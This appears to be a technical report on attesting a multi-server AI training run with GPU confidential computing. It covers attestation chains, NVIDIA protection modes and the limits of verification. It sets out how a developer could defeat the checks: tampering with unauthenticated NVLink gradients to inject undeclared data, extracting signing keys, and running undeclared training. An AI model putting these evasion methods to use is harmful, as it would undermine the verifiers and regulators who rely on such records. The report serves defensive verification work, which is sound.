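# Using GPU confidential computing to attest a whole multi-server training run

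## What it means for hardware to witness a training run

A large AI model is a file of numbers called weights. A training run sets those numbers by feeding a very large body of data through a program and adjusting the weights slightly after each portion, many thousands of times. The developer, the organisation that carries out the run, usually publishes some account of which data it used and which code it ran, but outsiders mostly have to take that account on trust. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is true even when the developer releases both code and data, because checking would mean repeating the whole run, and the repeat could still produce different weights.

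Confidential computing may offer a way around the problem. Recent server processors, and the GPUs that do most of the arithmetic in training, can sign statements about the software they are running, using a key that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to reach. If every chip signed such statements throughout a training run, the chips would serve as witnesses to it, and an outside verifier could check their signatures instead of repeating the run.

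### Why an outsider cannot repeat the run

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a language model with 1.61 billion weights, which is tiny compared with commercial models. Training took 29.5 days on six servers, each with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, or about 34,000 GPU-hours. Larger runs use thousands of GPUs, and hardly any regulator or customer could afford to repeat one.

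More money would not settle the matter, because the order in which a computer adds numbers can affect the result. Computers hold most of the numbers in training in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of digits and round after every operation. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in FP16, a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504. If a = 65504, b = −65504 and c = 1, then (a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1. But b + c is −65503, which FP16 cannot represent and rounds to −65504, so a + (b + c) = 0.

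A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip. Badash and colleagues fed chosen inputs to NVIDIA's matrix units to work out how each generation adds sixteen products. The A100's units add them in two groups of eight and keep 24 bits of the running sum, while the H100's add all sixteen at once and keep 25. In another of their examples, a short sum whose exact value is 0.002 gives 0.0020 on an A100 and 0 on an L40S. Results also differ because some chips round once when they compute a × b + c and others round twice, and because different makers' random-number generators draw different sequences from the same seed. These differences accumulate over a long run.

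A developer can make a run repeatable on its own machines, which Donaghy and colleagues call determinism. According to *DASH* (2026), a paper on faster deterministic training, industry increasingly treats this as standard practice, although the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a software library for a central operation in language models, can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. An outsider with other GPUs needs a stronger property, bitwise reproducibility, which means identical bits on different hardware. Without it, a mismatch doesn't show that the developer was dishonest, because an honest run can produce one too. Badash and colleagues warn that if a small tolerance is allowed, a malicious operator could hide deliberate changes inside it.

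### Hashes, signatures, nonces and certificates

Attestation relies on four standard cryptographic tools. The first is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, usually 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that give the same one. Publishing a hash therefore commits the publisher to a specific dataset or weights file without revealing it. A hash can only identify exact copies, because changing one bit of a file changes its hash completely. This is why the rounding differences described above are such a problem.

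A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this key signed exactly this message. The signature does not show that the message is true. It also does not show when the message was signed, so a cheater could replay an old one. To prevent this, the verifier picks a random number to use only once, called a nonce, and requires the signer to include it in the message.

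The verifier must also know that the public key belongs to a real chip. A certificate is a signed statement of what a key belongs to, and certificates form a chain. The manufacturer's root key signs the certificate of an intermediate key, which signs the next certificate, and so on down to a key inside one particular device. A verifier who already has the root public key can check every signature in the chain. For NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs (the H100 generation), *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a chain that runs through a device identity key to the attestation key, which signs the GPU's reports.

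### Attestation, from challenge to decision

The operator of an ordinary server can read or alter anything in its memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor or GPU whose memory and running code the rest of the machine cannot read or alter, even if an administrator is malicious or the host operating system is compromised. On current server CPUs, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts and shields from the host. NVIDIA's GPUs have a confidential mode that extends this protection to the GPU.

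Remote attestation is the procedure by which a distant party learns what is running inside. It goes as follows.

1. The verifier sends a fresh nonce to the machine.
2. The hardware supplies its measurements. These are hashes of the firmware, the software image and the settings, which it recorded as it loaded them and which later software cannot overwrite.
3. The hardware puts the measurements and the nonce into a report, usually with a small field that the software inside may fill as it likes, and signs the whole with its attestation key.
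4. The verifier checks the certificate chain, the signature and the nonce. It then compares each measurement with a reference value, the hash that the maker of the firmware or software has published for the genuine version.
5. The verifier decides. It may admit the server to the job, hand it a decryption key or turn it away.

NVIDIA runs one service that distributes reference values for its GPUs, another that reports whether a certificate is still valid, and a third that compares a GPU's report with the reference values for customers who do not want to do it themselves. Attesting a server with protected GPUs requires a CPU quote for the confidential virtual machine and a report from each GPU.

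The comparison in the fourth step identifies the software but does not evaluate it. If a training program contains a flaw or a hidden branch, its measurement will still match its reference value, so someone has to have read the program that was hashed.

### What a signature at start-up leaves out

The hardware takes these measurements when the software loads. Guo and colleagues argue that such a static attestation captures only the state at the start of training, whereas claims about a finished model depend on what happened afterwards. The measurement typically leaves out the training data, which may not yet be on the machine at launch. A program that reads its dataset from a network folder has the same measurement whichever dataset is in the folder. To connect the attestation with the released weights, an auditor would have to rerun the attested job and check whether it produced the same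 weights, which attestation was meant to make unnecessary.

The hardware's signature therefore has to be linked to what happens during the run. In one common method, the software inside the TEE generates its own key pair after launch and places a hash of the public key in the report's free field. Anything the software later signs with the private key can then be traced to the attested program. It can sign a record for each stage of the work, with hashes of the stage's inputs and outputs, so that the output hash in one record is the input hash in the next.

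Guo and colleagues built a system of this kind for federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together while each keeps its data at home. Each record binds the hashes of the input, the code and the output, and an auditor joins the records into a graph that leads to the final model. The common method keeps the signing key in the TEE's memory, where anyone who extracted it could sign anything and still look genuine. In this design, the hardware holds the key and signs each record. The full version would need small changes to the chip makers' firmware, so the prototype runs on AMD's existing confidential virtual machines and gives a slightly weaker guarantee. It lowered training throughput by less than 12%.

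### A training cluster and one step through it

A training cluster consists of many similar servers, called nodes. A typical node holds eight GPUs, each with fast memory inside its package. NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection, joins the GPUs to one another. PCIe, a slower and more general link, joins them to the CPU and the network cards. The network cards connect each node to the others and, in most clusters, to shared storage that holds the training data.

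Each step of the Open-1B run consumed 4,718,592 tokens (fragments of words), or 98,304 for each of the 48 GPUs. The CPU fetches the text from storage, groups it into batches and sends them to the GPU over PCIe. The GPU runs the model forward on its batch and computes the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted each next token. It then works backwards through the model to compute the gradient, which gives, for every weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change as that weight increases.

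This arrangement, in which every worker uses the same weights on different data, is data parallelism. The workers have to agree on one gradient before they change the weights, so they average theirs:

g = (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{N−1}) / N

An all-reduce sums the gradients from all the GPUs and leaves each GPU with a copy of the result. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the usual ring method with three GPUs, each of which splits its gradient into chunks a, b and c. In the first round, GPU 0 sends its a to GPU 1, GPU 1 sends its b to GPU 2, and GPU 2 sends its c to GPU 0. Each GPU adds the chunk it receives to its own. In the second round, the GPUs pass on these partial sums, which gives GPU 2 the full sum for a, GPU 0 the full sum for b and GPU 1 the full sum for c. Two more rounds pass the full sums around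 the ring until every GPU has all three. With N GPUs, a ring all-reduce takes 2(N − 1) rounds.

Each GPU then applies the same update, θₜ₊₁ = Opt(θₜ, gₜ, sₜ), where θ is the weights and s is the optimiser state, the running averages of past gradients that the update rule needs. Open-1B used a variation in which each server kept one copy of the weights, spread over its eight GPUs. The GPUs combined gradients within each server, and the servers then combined theirs over the network. At this batch size, the run's 400 billion tokens take about 85,000 steps.

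Models too large for one GPU also need tensor parallelism, which cuts the weight matrices into slices. Each GPU computes part of a layer's output, and the GPUs combine the parts before the next layer begins, so they exchange data inside every layer as well as at the end of the step. Changing the number of slices changes the order in which numbers are added, which changes the rounding. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) shows that a trained model gives different results when it runs on a different number of GPUs.

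During all this, data repeatedly leaves the chips:

| Path | What travels along it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Storage to CPU | Training data; weights and optimiser state after a restart | Throughout the run |
| CPU to GPU, over PCIe | Batches, programs and commands | Every step |
| GPU to GPU, over NVLink | Gradients; with tensor parallelism, partial results of each layer | Many times in a step |
| Server to server, over the network | Gradients, and partial results if a layer spans servers | Every step |
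| GPU to storage, by way of the CPU | Checkpoints (saved copies from which training can resume) and the final weights | At intervals and at the end |

Lee and colleagues adopt NVIDIA's assumption that only the CPU and GPU packages can be trusted. GPU memory is inside the trusted packages, but the server's main memory is on separate modules, so the CPU has to encrypt it. On every path in the table, someone who controls the machine could change a batch or a gradient without changing any measurement, so the devices at both ends would still attest correctly.

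The two ends can fix this by sharing a secret key, encrypting what they send and attaching an authentication tag, a short value that only a holder of the key can compute. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects anything that does not match. A ring all-reduce repeats this work in every round. A GPU in the middle of the ring also has to decrypt each finished chunk and encrypt it again before passing it on, so the work grows with the number of GPUs. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt both PCIe and NVLink traffic (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026), but the protected mode for eight-GPU H100 servers leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted.

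### Other ways to check a run

Parts of a training run can be repeated if the developer prepares for it. Donaghy and colleagues wrote arithmetic routines that return the same bits on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors. They also fixed the order of the data and of every all-reduce, and released a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for each step. Anyone can replay a single step on one machine by imitating the 48 GPUs in turn, and many auditors together could cover the run. However, training on six servers was about five times slower than with optimised standard software, and the method as they use it requires the developer to release its data and weights. In Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues' *Verde* (2025), several hired trainers run the same job and a referee settles any disagreement, which assumes that at least one trainer is honest. Badash and colleagues reproduce on a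 CPU the exact output of unmodified GPU matrix code, which could eventually remove the speed penalty. Their simulator matched every bit in 100,000 small random multiplications, but it takes 40 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4096 × 4096 matrices, and they have not yet built it into a whole model.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a computation gave the stated result, using mathematics instead of trusted hardware. It keeps the private inputs hidden and takes far less time to check than the computation took. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, judges training substantially harder to prove than using a finished model. According to figures collected in *zkLLMPoT* by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), the Kaizen system needs 882 seconds of proving per training step for an image network with 10.1 million weights. At that rate, 85,000 steps would take about 2.4 years, for a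 network with less than a hundredth of Open-1B's weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* by Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step on language models, but only for fine-tuning that updates a small set of added weights, and these figures need independent confirmation. Liang and colleagues prove the trained model's loss instead of the training run. The developer commits to its weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the proof establishes the loss that the weights reach on those texts, but not which data produced the weights. They estimate that the proof would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, based on adding up benchmarks of separate operations.

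The third route is a log that a verifier can sample. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea and argued that forging such a log would take at least as much work as training, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites later attacks that produce false proofs with little work. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) tests a developer's training transcript for signs of tampering, but concedes that its defences miss a modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every update in a signed chain of hashes, with fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after the update, and replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random. If replay were the only safeguard, a developer who falsified k updates would escape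 detection with probability 0.99ᵏ, which is 37% for 100 updates and under 1% for 500. The system added at most 19% to the time per step for a model of 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs.

Its weak point is the signer, an obfuscated program on the developer's machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can neither forge nor extract it. A TEE could do the signing in hardware. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), on training with a formal privacy guarantee, already combines the two approaches. A CPU's TEE holds the model and the optimiser state, and it recomputes a random sample of the results returned by an unprotected GPU.

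## Stating the claim and whom it must convince

The claim that a model "was trained with confidential computing" could mean anything from a setting on one GPU to a full account of where the weights came from. The developer therefore has to settle the wording of the certificate before the run begins, because the wording determines which evidence the machines must produce during the run, and most of that evidence can't be collected afterwards.

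### A hypothetical run

The rest of this report uses the example of a hypothetical developer that trains a dense language model, meaning one that uses all of its weights on every token. The figures for this example are invented.

| Item | Hypothetical run |
|---|---|
| Machines | 128 servers with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs each, 1,024 GPUs in all |
| Model | Dense, 41 billion weights (82 GB at 2 bytes per weight) |
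| Training data | 6 trillion tokens stored as 4-byte numbers (24 TB), or 187.5 GB per server if the servers share it equally |
| Checkpoints | One every hour |

This run has about 21 times as many GPUs as Open-1B, 25 times as many weights and 15 times as many tokens. The B200 is a Blackwell GPU, and NVIDIA (2025) states in its white paper on confidential computing that a single confidential virtual machine (CVM) can hold up to eight Blackwell GPUs. Each server can therefore run as one CVM, and the verifier should expect at least 128 CPU quotes and 1,024 GPU reports.

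### Five claims of rising strength

The developer could make any of the following claims. Each one includes those above it.

1. This is a genuine B200, and it was in protected mode.
2. A server with eight such GPUs started a known software image.
3. That software read the training data to which the developer had committed.
4. All 128 servers did so, and together they produced the released weights.
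5. Nothing else contributed to the released weights.

A GPU report is enough for the claim about the GPU. After the usual checks, the verifier reads the firmware and the mode from the report. The mode matters because NVIDIA also offers a developer-tools mode that keeps encryption on but lets software read the GPU's performance counters, which can reveal something about the work in progress. Passing the check doesn't show that the GPU will do any work, since it could sit idle afterwards.

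To determine which software started, the verifier also needs the CPU quote and a reference value for the image. It must link the quote to the GPU reports, because otherwise the developer could present one machine's quote with reports from eight GPUs elsewhere. The hardware provides a starting point for this link. When a protected GPU starts, the driver inside the CVM and the GPU's firmware agree on a session key, and GPU programs can run only after the GPU has passed attestation.

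The claim about data needs evidence from the run itself, because the start-up measurements do not cover it. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) draws on earlier work on proofs of execution. Such a proof must show that the attested operation ran and that only its latest execution influenced the output.

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, demonstrate one way to do this for small models. Their training program runs in a TEE on an Intel processor. It hashes each input file while loading it into protected memory, so that nobody can swap the file between hashing and use. When training ends, it signs a single statement containing the hashes of the dataset, the training settings, the model's architecture and the finished weights. A verifier can then tell which data the program used, but not whether the developer had any right to use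 it. *Laminator* relies on certificates from outside organisations to establish where the data came from. Its largest model had 14.7 million weights, and one program processed all the training data. The hypothetical model is nearly 2,800 times larger, and each server processes only a fraction of the data.

To check the claim about all 128 servers, the verifier therefore needs a fixed list of the machines. If the developer submits evidence from only 127, the remaining one could have added anything to the gradients. The servers must also authenticate one another, so that an all-reduce accepts contributions only from machines on the list. The records must also form an unbroken chain of hashes that ends at the file the developer releases.

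Matching hashes don't prove that the record is complete. Guo and colleagues consider one participant who alters data in transit and another who leaves out someone's contribution when combining the updates. The alteration makes two records disagree, so an auditor sees a gap. After the omission, every remaining hash still matches, and the auditor can detect it only by knowing what the complete graph should look like. In the hypothetical run, the complete graph includes a contribution from each of the 128 servers at every step. With artificial records for 100 participants over 1,000 rounds, Guo and colleagues' auditor verified the signatures and built the graph in 19 seconds.

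### Why attestation cannot show that nothing else contributed

The fifth claim needs a different kind of evidence from the first four. A signature shows that a particular chip did something. Guo and colleagues describe each of their records as an existence proof, which establishes that the specified code performed the stated operation at least once. Machines outside the job sign nothing, but that doesn't show they were idle.

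The developer could, for example, train a model for months on undeclared data and commit to the result as the starting weights of the attested run. It could have another model write part of the dataset, or try hundreds of settings on other machines and attest only the run that used the best ones. In each case, the evidence for the first four claims would still be valid.

Careful design can close part of this gap. If the attested program generates the starting weights itself from a published random seed, the developer cannot bring in weights from an earlier run. Liu and Sharma certify that no undeclared updates entered a run, and they do this by giving the verifier the full starting state. An attested run could support the same claim, since it concerns the path from the starting weights to the final ones, provided the records are complete and the program logs every input it accepts. The claim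 does not cover how the developer chose the data or the settings.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make a useful distinction between checking that a developer's declared uses of computing power are accurate and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second task means accounting for the work of every chip in the known data centres and looking for hidden ones. Their proposed sources of evidence include power meters, devices that tap the network between chips, interviews with staff, whistleblowers and intelligence services. They add that a verifier who only wants a positive claim about how the chips were used could skip some of this. For most developers, the sensible certificate would make the fourth claim and state that it does not make the fifth.

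### The developer as the suspect

Confidential computing was developed for a different problem, in which a company that rents a server (the tenant) does not want the operator to read or change its work. NVIDIA lists the technology's main goals as keeping the host from reading or altering the code and data in the virtual machine, and preventing basic physical attacks such as eavesdropping on the connections between chips. The tenant requests and checks the attestation. Nobody has to doubt the tenant's own program, because the tenant is the one who wants protection.

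In a training claim, the developer is both the tenant and the party with a reason to cheat. The verifier is an outsider who may never touch the machines. A CVM hides its contents from the verifier as well as the operator, so a dishonest developer could do what it liked inside one. The verifier must therefore know the software image in advance, and the image must give the developer no way to log in and change things later.

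Secrets inside the CVM are another problem. An ordinary tenant has good reason to protect its signing key, but a suspect developer has a reason to copy the key out and sign records of work that never took place. Guo and colleagues raise the same concern about the keys that protect network connections.

Missing evidence also matters more when the developer is under suspicion. NVIDIA treats denial of service, such as cutting the power to a GPU, as outside the scope of its protections because it inconveniences the tenant without revealing or corrupting anything. But a suspect developer might benefit from a crash that erased an hour of records showing a violation. Guo and colleagues accept that they can detect a departure from the agreed training procedure but cannot force a participant to produce evidence. The rules must therefore count a missing record against the developer, while allowing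 for the genuine failures that are certain to occur in a long run on 1,024 GPUs.

Researchers who distrust the developer differ on how much power they assume it has. Duddu and colleagues assume it controls everything outside the TEE, including the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines. Guo and colleagues assume it can also read the TEE's memory through side channels, which are indirect traces such as timing. They exclude physical extraction of keys from a separate security processor because of the cost and expertise it requires.

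### A rented cloud, a private data centre and a rival state

How much these assumptions matter depends on who has the machines. In a rented cloud, the developer and the operator are separate companies, and the developer cannot open the servers. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) treats the cloud provider as a disinterested third party, on the grounds that it would lose more in reputation and future revenue by tampering with its own servers than it could gain. This is plausible for a large provider with many customers, but less so if the provider has a financial stake in the developer.

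The verifier still has to know that the job ran in the cloud, because ordinary attestation identifies the code but not where it ran. Rezabek and colleagues add evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records how a machine started up and holds a certificate from the cloud provider. Their system compares the TPM's measurements with those in the CPU quote and rejects the evidence if they disagree. The comparison is meant to catch a developer who runs the job on its own hardware and uses a TPM signature from a real cloud machine. The prototype ran on Intel servers in Google's cloud. If the link to the TPM fails, the verifier has only ordinary attestation.

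A developer that trains in its own data centre is also the operator. It controls the storage, the network and the host software, and it has unlimited time with the hardware, which the chip makers do not promise will withstand sophisticated physical attacks. The signatures therefore deserve less confidence than the same signatures from a rented cloud. An outsider would also want some control over the building. Baker and colleagues mention tamper-evident enclosures, cameras and random inspections, which would add a good deal of work to a check that is supposed to take little.

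The hardest case is one state checking another. The state being checked may be able to compel its companies to cooperate and may have the resources to attack the chips. The verifying state may not trust the chips' supplier. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers and unsolved technical problems among the main weaknesses of relying on security features in the chips, and they warn that insecure chips may need replacing. They also note that a rational cheater will cheat where the system is least likely to catch it. Even a flawless certificate for the declared run would be of little use if nobody were looking for undeclared runs, so this verifier needs the fifth claim more than other verifiers do.

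*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that a TEE hash a model's weights and code, so that a verifier can confirm that the same model went through training, evaluation and deployment. It estimates that this is one to four years away and leaves open whether the TEEs in existing AI chips can be made secure enough. Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of high-end chips running for several months, so the hypothetical run, with 1,024 GPUs, would be at or below the bottom of their range.

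### Integrity and confidentiality on each link

Integrity means that nobody has altered the data, and confidentiality means that nobody has read it. The vendors provide both together, but a training claim depends mainly on integrity. The released weights are still the product of the declared run if the operator reads a gradient on its way between two servers, but not if the operator changes it.

NVIDIA uses a standard method called AES-GCM for both the encryption and the authentication tags. The sender and the receiver each count the messages, so an old message fails the check if it is sent again. NVIDIA warns that encryption alone would not be enough, because someone could tamper with the encrypted data and introduce unnoticed errors. The training claim depends on the tags, which reveal such tampering. Lee and colleagues identify the tag as the part that is hard to compute in parallel on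 GPUs, so a developer with nothing to hide might save little time by keeping the tags and dropping the encryption.

| Link | What an alteration could do | Who might want secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Storage to CPU | Bring in undeclared training data | The developer, if the data are private |
| CPU to GPU, over PCIe | Change a batch after the software has hashed it | The developer |
| GPU to GPU, over NVLink | Change gradients or partial results | The developer |
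| Server to server | Add a contribution from a machine outside the job | The developer |
| Checkpoints to storage and back | Replace the weights at a restart | The developer, until it releases the model |
| Signed records to the verifier | Remove or replace evidence | Usually nobody, since the records can hold hashes in place of the data |

Every link in the table needs integrity. Confidentiality is mostly a commercial matter. A developer renting cloud hardware may care about it a great deal, because the operator could otherwise copy the model. Between states, confidentiality may be a condition of any agreement, so Baker and colleagues suggest tests that run inside protected hardware and release only a small result, such as pass or fail.

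The keys used to sign the records and authenticate the links are the exception. They must stay secret, even from the developer, whether or not the developer wants its data kept secret.

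## Choosing the GPU generation and protection mode

NVIDIA uses the term confidential computing for several arrangements, some of which protect more of the server than others. A server with eight H100s and a server with eight B200s can both pass attestation, but only the B200s encrypt the data they send one another. The developer has to choose an arrangement before buying or renting machines, and the certificate should name the chosen arrangement.

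### How data gets into a protected GPU

The CPU stops devices from reading a CVM's memory, so a GPU cannot fetch its work directly from there. NVIDIA gets around this with a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can also read. A batch of training data passes through it as follows.

1. The driver inside the CVM encrypts the batch with the session key that it shares with the GPU, and attaches an authentication tag.
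2. The driver writes the encrypted batch to the bounce buffer.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the batch, checks the tag and decrypts the contents into GPU memory. If the tag is wrong, the transfer fails with an error.

Results return by the same route. The host can read only encrypted data and cannot change a batch without causing an error. On newer machines, the TDISP standard can connect the GPU to the CVM without the buffer if the CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them support it.

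The CPU needs Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. NVIDIA recommends that AMD processors also have SEV-SNP, which protects the CVM's memory against alteration as well as reading. On AMD processors, a training claim should require SEV-SNP, because a host that could alter the CVM's memory could change a batch before the driver encrypted it, and the tag would then authenticate the altered batch.

The H100 and B200 hold data unencrypted. Their memory sits in the same package as the processor, and the GPU protects it by blocking outside access. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips sit outside the package, encrypts the traffic to its memory, according to the release notes for NVIDIA's driver 580 (NVIDIA, 2025). To change weights held in an H100, an attacker would have to get inside the package, and NVIDIA does not promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

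### One H100 for each virtual machine

NVIDIA's original mode gives each CVM a single GPU. It works with AMD's Milan and Genoa server processors or Intel's Emerald Rapids, and requires driver 550 or later. Driver 580 added support for several CVMs on one server, each with its own GPU.

In this mode, GPUs in different CVMs cannot exchange data directly, so there is no NVLink traffic to intercept, but training on many GPUs becomes very awkward. For an all-reduce, each GPU would have to send its gradient through a bounce buffer to its CVM. The CVM would send it over the network to the next CVM, which would pass it through another bounce buffer to its own GPU. The training software would also have to protect the connection between the CVMs.

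The hypothetical run would need 1,024 CVMs in this mode, and the verifier would have to check a CPU quote from each. The model would also not fit on one GPU, because its weights take up 82 GB and the H100s in NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers have 80 GB each. Gradients and optimiser state would need additional memory. The single-GPU mode is better suited to training or fine-tuning a small model, where one CPU quote and one GPU report can cover the whole job.

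### Eight H100s with unencrypted links

NVIDIA introduced Protected PCIe for larger jobs. It assigns all eight H100 or H200 GPUs in a server, and the four NVSwitch chips that route traffic between them, to a single CVM. It works only on air-cooled servers of this design. According to NVIDIA, it requires driver 570 or later, and Intel's Granite Rapids processors also support the mode.

Data still travel encrypted between the CPU and the GPUs, but NVIDIA removed encryption from NVLink to improve performance. To partly compensate, attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs, so a verifier can check that each switch runs genuine firmware in the right configuration. This would expose an operator who loaded altered firmware onto a switch, but not one who tampered with the wiring between the chips.

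Protected PCIe can also crash a long run. AES-GCM needs a different counter value for every message sent under one key, so the key has to change before the values run out. NVIDIA states in its white paper that its software replaces keys automatically, but the release notes for driver 580 exclude both Protected PCIe and the B200's single-GPU mode from this feature. If the values run out in Protected PCIe, transfers fail and the application crashes.

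According to the same release notes, someone with administrator or physical access could collect the encrypted traffic and try to break the key. An attacker who succeeded could forge tags as well as read data. NVIDIA's remedy is to shut down the CVM and start it again, which creates new keys. The developer would therefore have to plan restarts, attest the server again after each one and show that training resumed from the right checkpoint.

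### How an open link could change the model

Tampering is a bigger threat to a training claim than eavesdropping, on NVLink as on the other links. Protected PCIe puts no authentication tags on NVLink messages, so the receiving GPU cannot cryptographically detect a change.

Consider one chunk of the gradient in a ring all-reduce over N GPUs. GPU 0 sends its value a₀ to GPU 1, which should compute a₀ + a₁ and pass the result on. Suppose an attacker changes a₀ to a₀ + δ on the way. GPU 1 accepts this, every later partial sum contains δ, and all N GPUs end up with

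g′ = (a₀ + a₁ + … + a_{N−1} + δ) / N = g + δ/N

The attacker can shift the average gradient by any amount d by choosing δ = N × d. This d could be a gradient that another computer calculated from undeclared text. The model would then learn from that text even though no server in the job loaded it.

The signed records would not reveal the change, because the software inside the CVM hashes the GPUs' output after every GPU has received the same altered gradient. All copies of the weights still agree, and the hash of each checkpoint still matches the next record. A change made in the second half of the all-reduce would be easier to detect. At that stage the GPUs pass around finished sums, so the altered chunk would reach only the GPUs further along the ring. The copies of the weights would then differ, and comparing their hashes would show it.

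An auditor who replayed the affected step, as Donaghy and colleagues allow, would catch the change in either half. But the auditor would need the data, and the arithmetic would have to give the same bits every time.

The training program could perhaps check the sums itself. All the GPUs would share a secret random vector r. Each would compute the number r · gᵢ from its own gradient and send it to the others over the encrypted path through the CPU. After the all-reduce, each GPU would check that r · (g₀ + … + g_{N−1}) equals the sum of those numbers. A large alteration would almost certainly fail the check, but the check would have to allow a small tolerance for rounding, so small alterations could go undetected. Partial results in tensor parallelism would need separate checks. The idea would need testing before anyone relied on it.

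Such an attack would be difficult. The links run inside the server and carry enormous amounts of data, so the attacker would need specialised equipment to change chosen values without disturbing the rest. In a rented cloud whose provider has no stake in the result, a verifier might reasonably accept Protected PCIe and record the unprotected links as a known weakness. Accepting it is much harder to justify in the developer's own data centre, and a state checking a rival should not accept the mode at all.

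### Encrypted links on Blackwell

NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits for encrypting NVLink traffic at close to full speed, but this feature reached customers later than NVIDIA's white paper suggests. The August 2025 white paper describes a CVM with up to eight Blackwell GPUs and encrypted NVLink. The release notes from the same month list a limit of one GPU per CVM and describe it as temporary.

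In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user found that NVLink did not appear when a confidential virtual machine had eight GPUs. A reply said that a later release would support the B200. The user later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems were working with driver 590 and full NVLink encryption. This confirmation is useful because it comes from outside NVIDIA, but the user did not explain how they had checked the encryption.

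Two other sources suggest that the mode has shipped. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* page lists the B200 and B300 for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use with confidential containers, which are applications packaged to run inside a CVM. BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* reports the cloud company Corvex's claim that it completed a production deployment on 3 March 2026 with Intel processors and encrypted traffic between GPUs.

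NVIDIA has also published a test on a B300 server with Intel TDX and driver 595.71.05, which found that protection modestly slowed the running of an already trained language model. The test does not show how the GPUs respond to tampering. A more useful experiment for a verifier would alter traffic on an encrypted NVLink connection and record whether the receiving GPU rejected it. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

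To support a claim about a training run, the developer should also get written confirmation from NVIDIA that the receiving GPU checks a tag on NVLink messages and refuses old ones. The white paper states that NVIDIA's GPUs use AES-GCM on all paths in and out, which would mean that NVLink messages carry tags and counters. But this cannot be true of every mode, because the same document describes unencrypted NVLink under Protected PCIe. Its description of the Blackwell mode says that the NVLink path is encrypted but does not mention authentication separately. The developer also needs written confirmation that the chosen driver can replace its keys during a run, because driver 580 could not do this on the B200.

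For confidential containers, NVIDIA requires all GPUs on a server to use the protected mode and belong to the same confidential virtual machine (CVM). This helps the verifier because the developer cannot set aside any GPUs in an attested server for undeclared work outside the CVM.

### A whole rack as one protected system

The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack connects 72 Rubin GPUs over NVLink. Its 36 CPUs are NVIDIA's own Vera chips, so it does not depend on Intel or AMD for the CPU's part of the protection. NVIDIA (2026) introduced the Rubin platform on 5 January 2026. NVIDIA's current platform page describes the rack as a single security domain that covers the GPUs, the CPUs and the connections between them. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus and that each GPU has 3.6 TB per second of NVLink bandwidth, twice that of a GPU in a Blackwell rack.

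A larger domain would simplify a training claim. The 1,024 GPUs of the hypothetical run would occupy 15 racks, the last only partly filled, instead of 128 eight-GPU servers. Much of the traffic that now crosses the network between servers would stay on NVLink. It isn't yet clear how a verifier would check such a rack. NVIDIA's phrase "unified security domain" could mean one signed statement for the whole rack, or up to 108 statements from individual chips that the verifier would have to combine.

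At NVIDIA's GTC event in Washington, the company's Ian Buck said that Amazon, Google Cloud and the AI company Ineffable Intelligence were using Vera Rubin systems in production, and that NVIDIA was making more than 1,000 racks a month (MarketBeat, *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*). But customers can run a rack without the protected mode, so these figures do not show how many use it. No customer seems to have confirmed publicly that a rack-wide protected system is running, let alone that it has trained a model.

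NVIDIA widened the range of supported systems in October 2026. A Chinese news report, 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), lists Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks among the additions, along with Rubin NVL8 servers, which have eight GPUs and conventional x86 processors. The report does not state whether all 72 GPUs in a Blackwell rack share one boundary.

The same announcement introduced Confidential Bare Metal, in which the customer's software runs directly on a dedicated machine instead of in a virtual machine. NVIDIA aims it at AI companies that want to use other people's data centres without exposing their models. The customer manages the whole software stack and does its own checks of the environment. This is a problem when the customer is the party being verified, because it controls an operating system that would otherwise sit outside the protected boundary. The measurements would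 have to cover that entire system, and the verifier would have to know what was in it.

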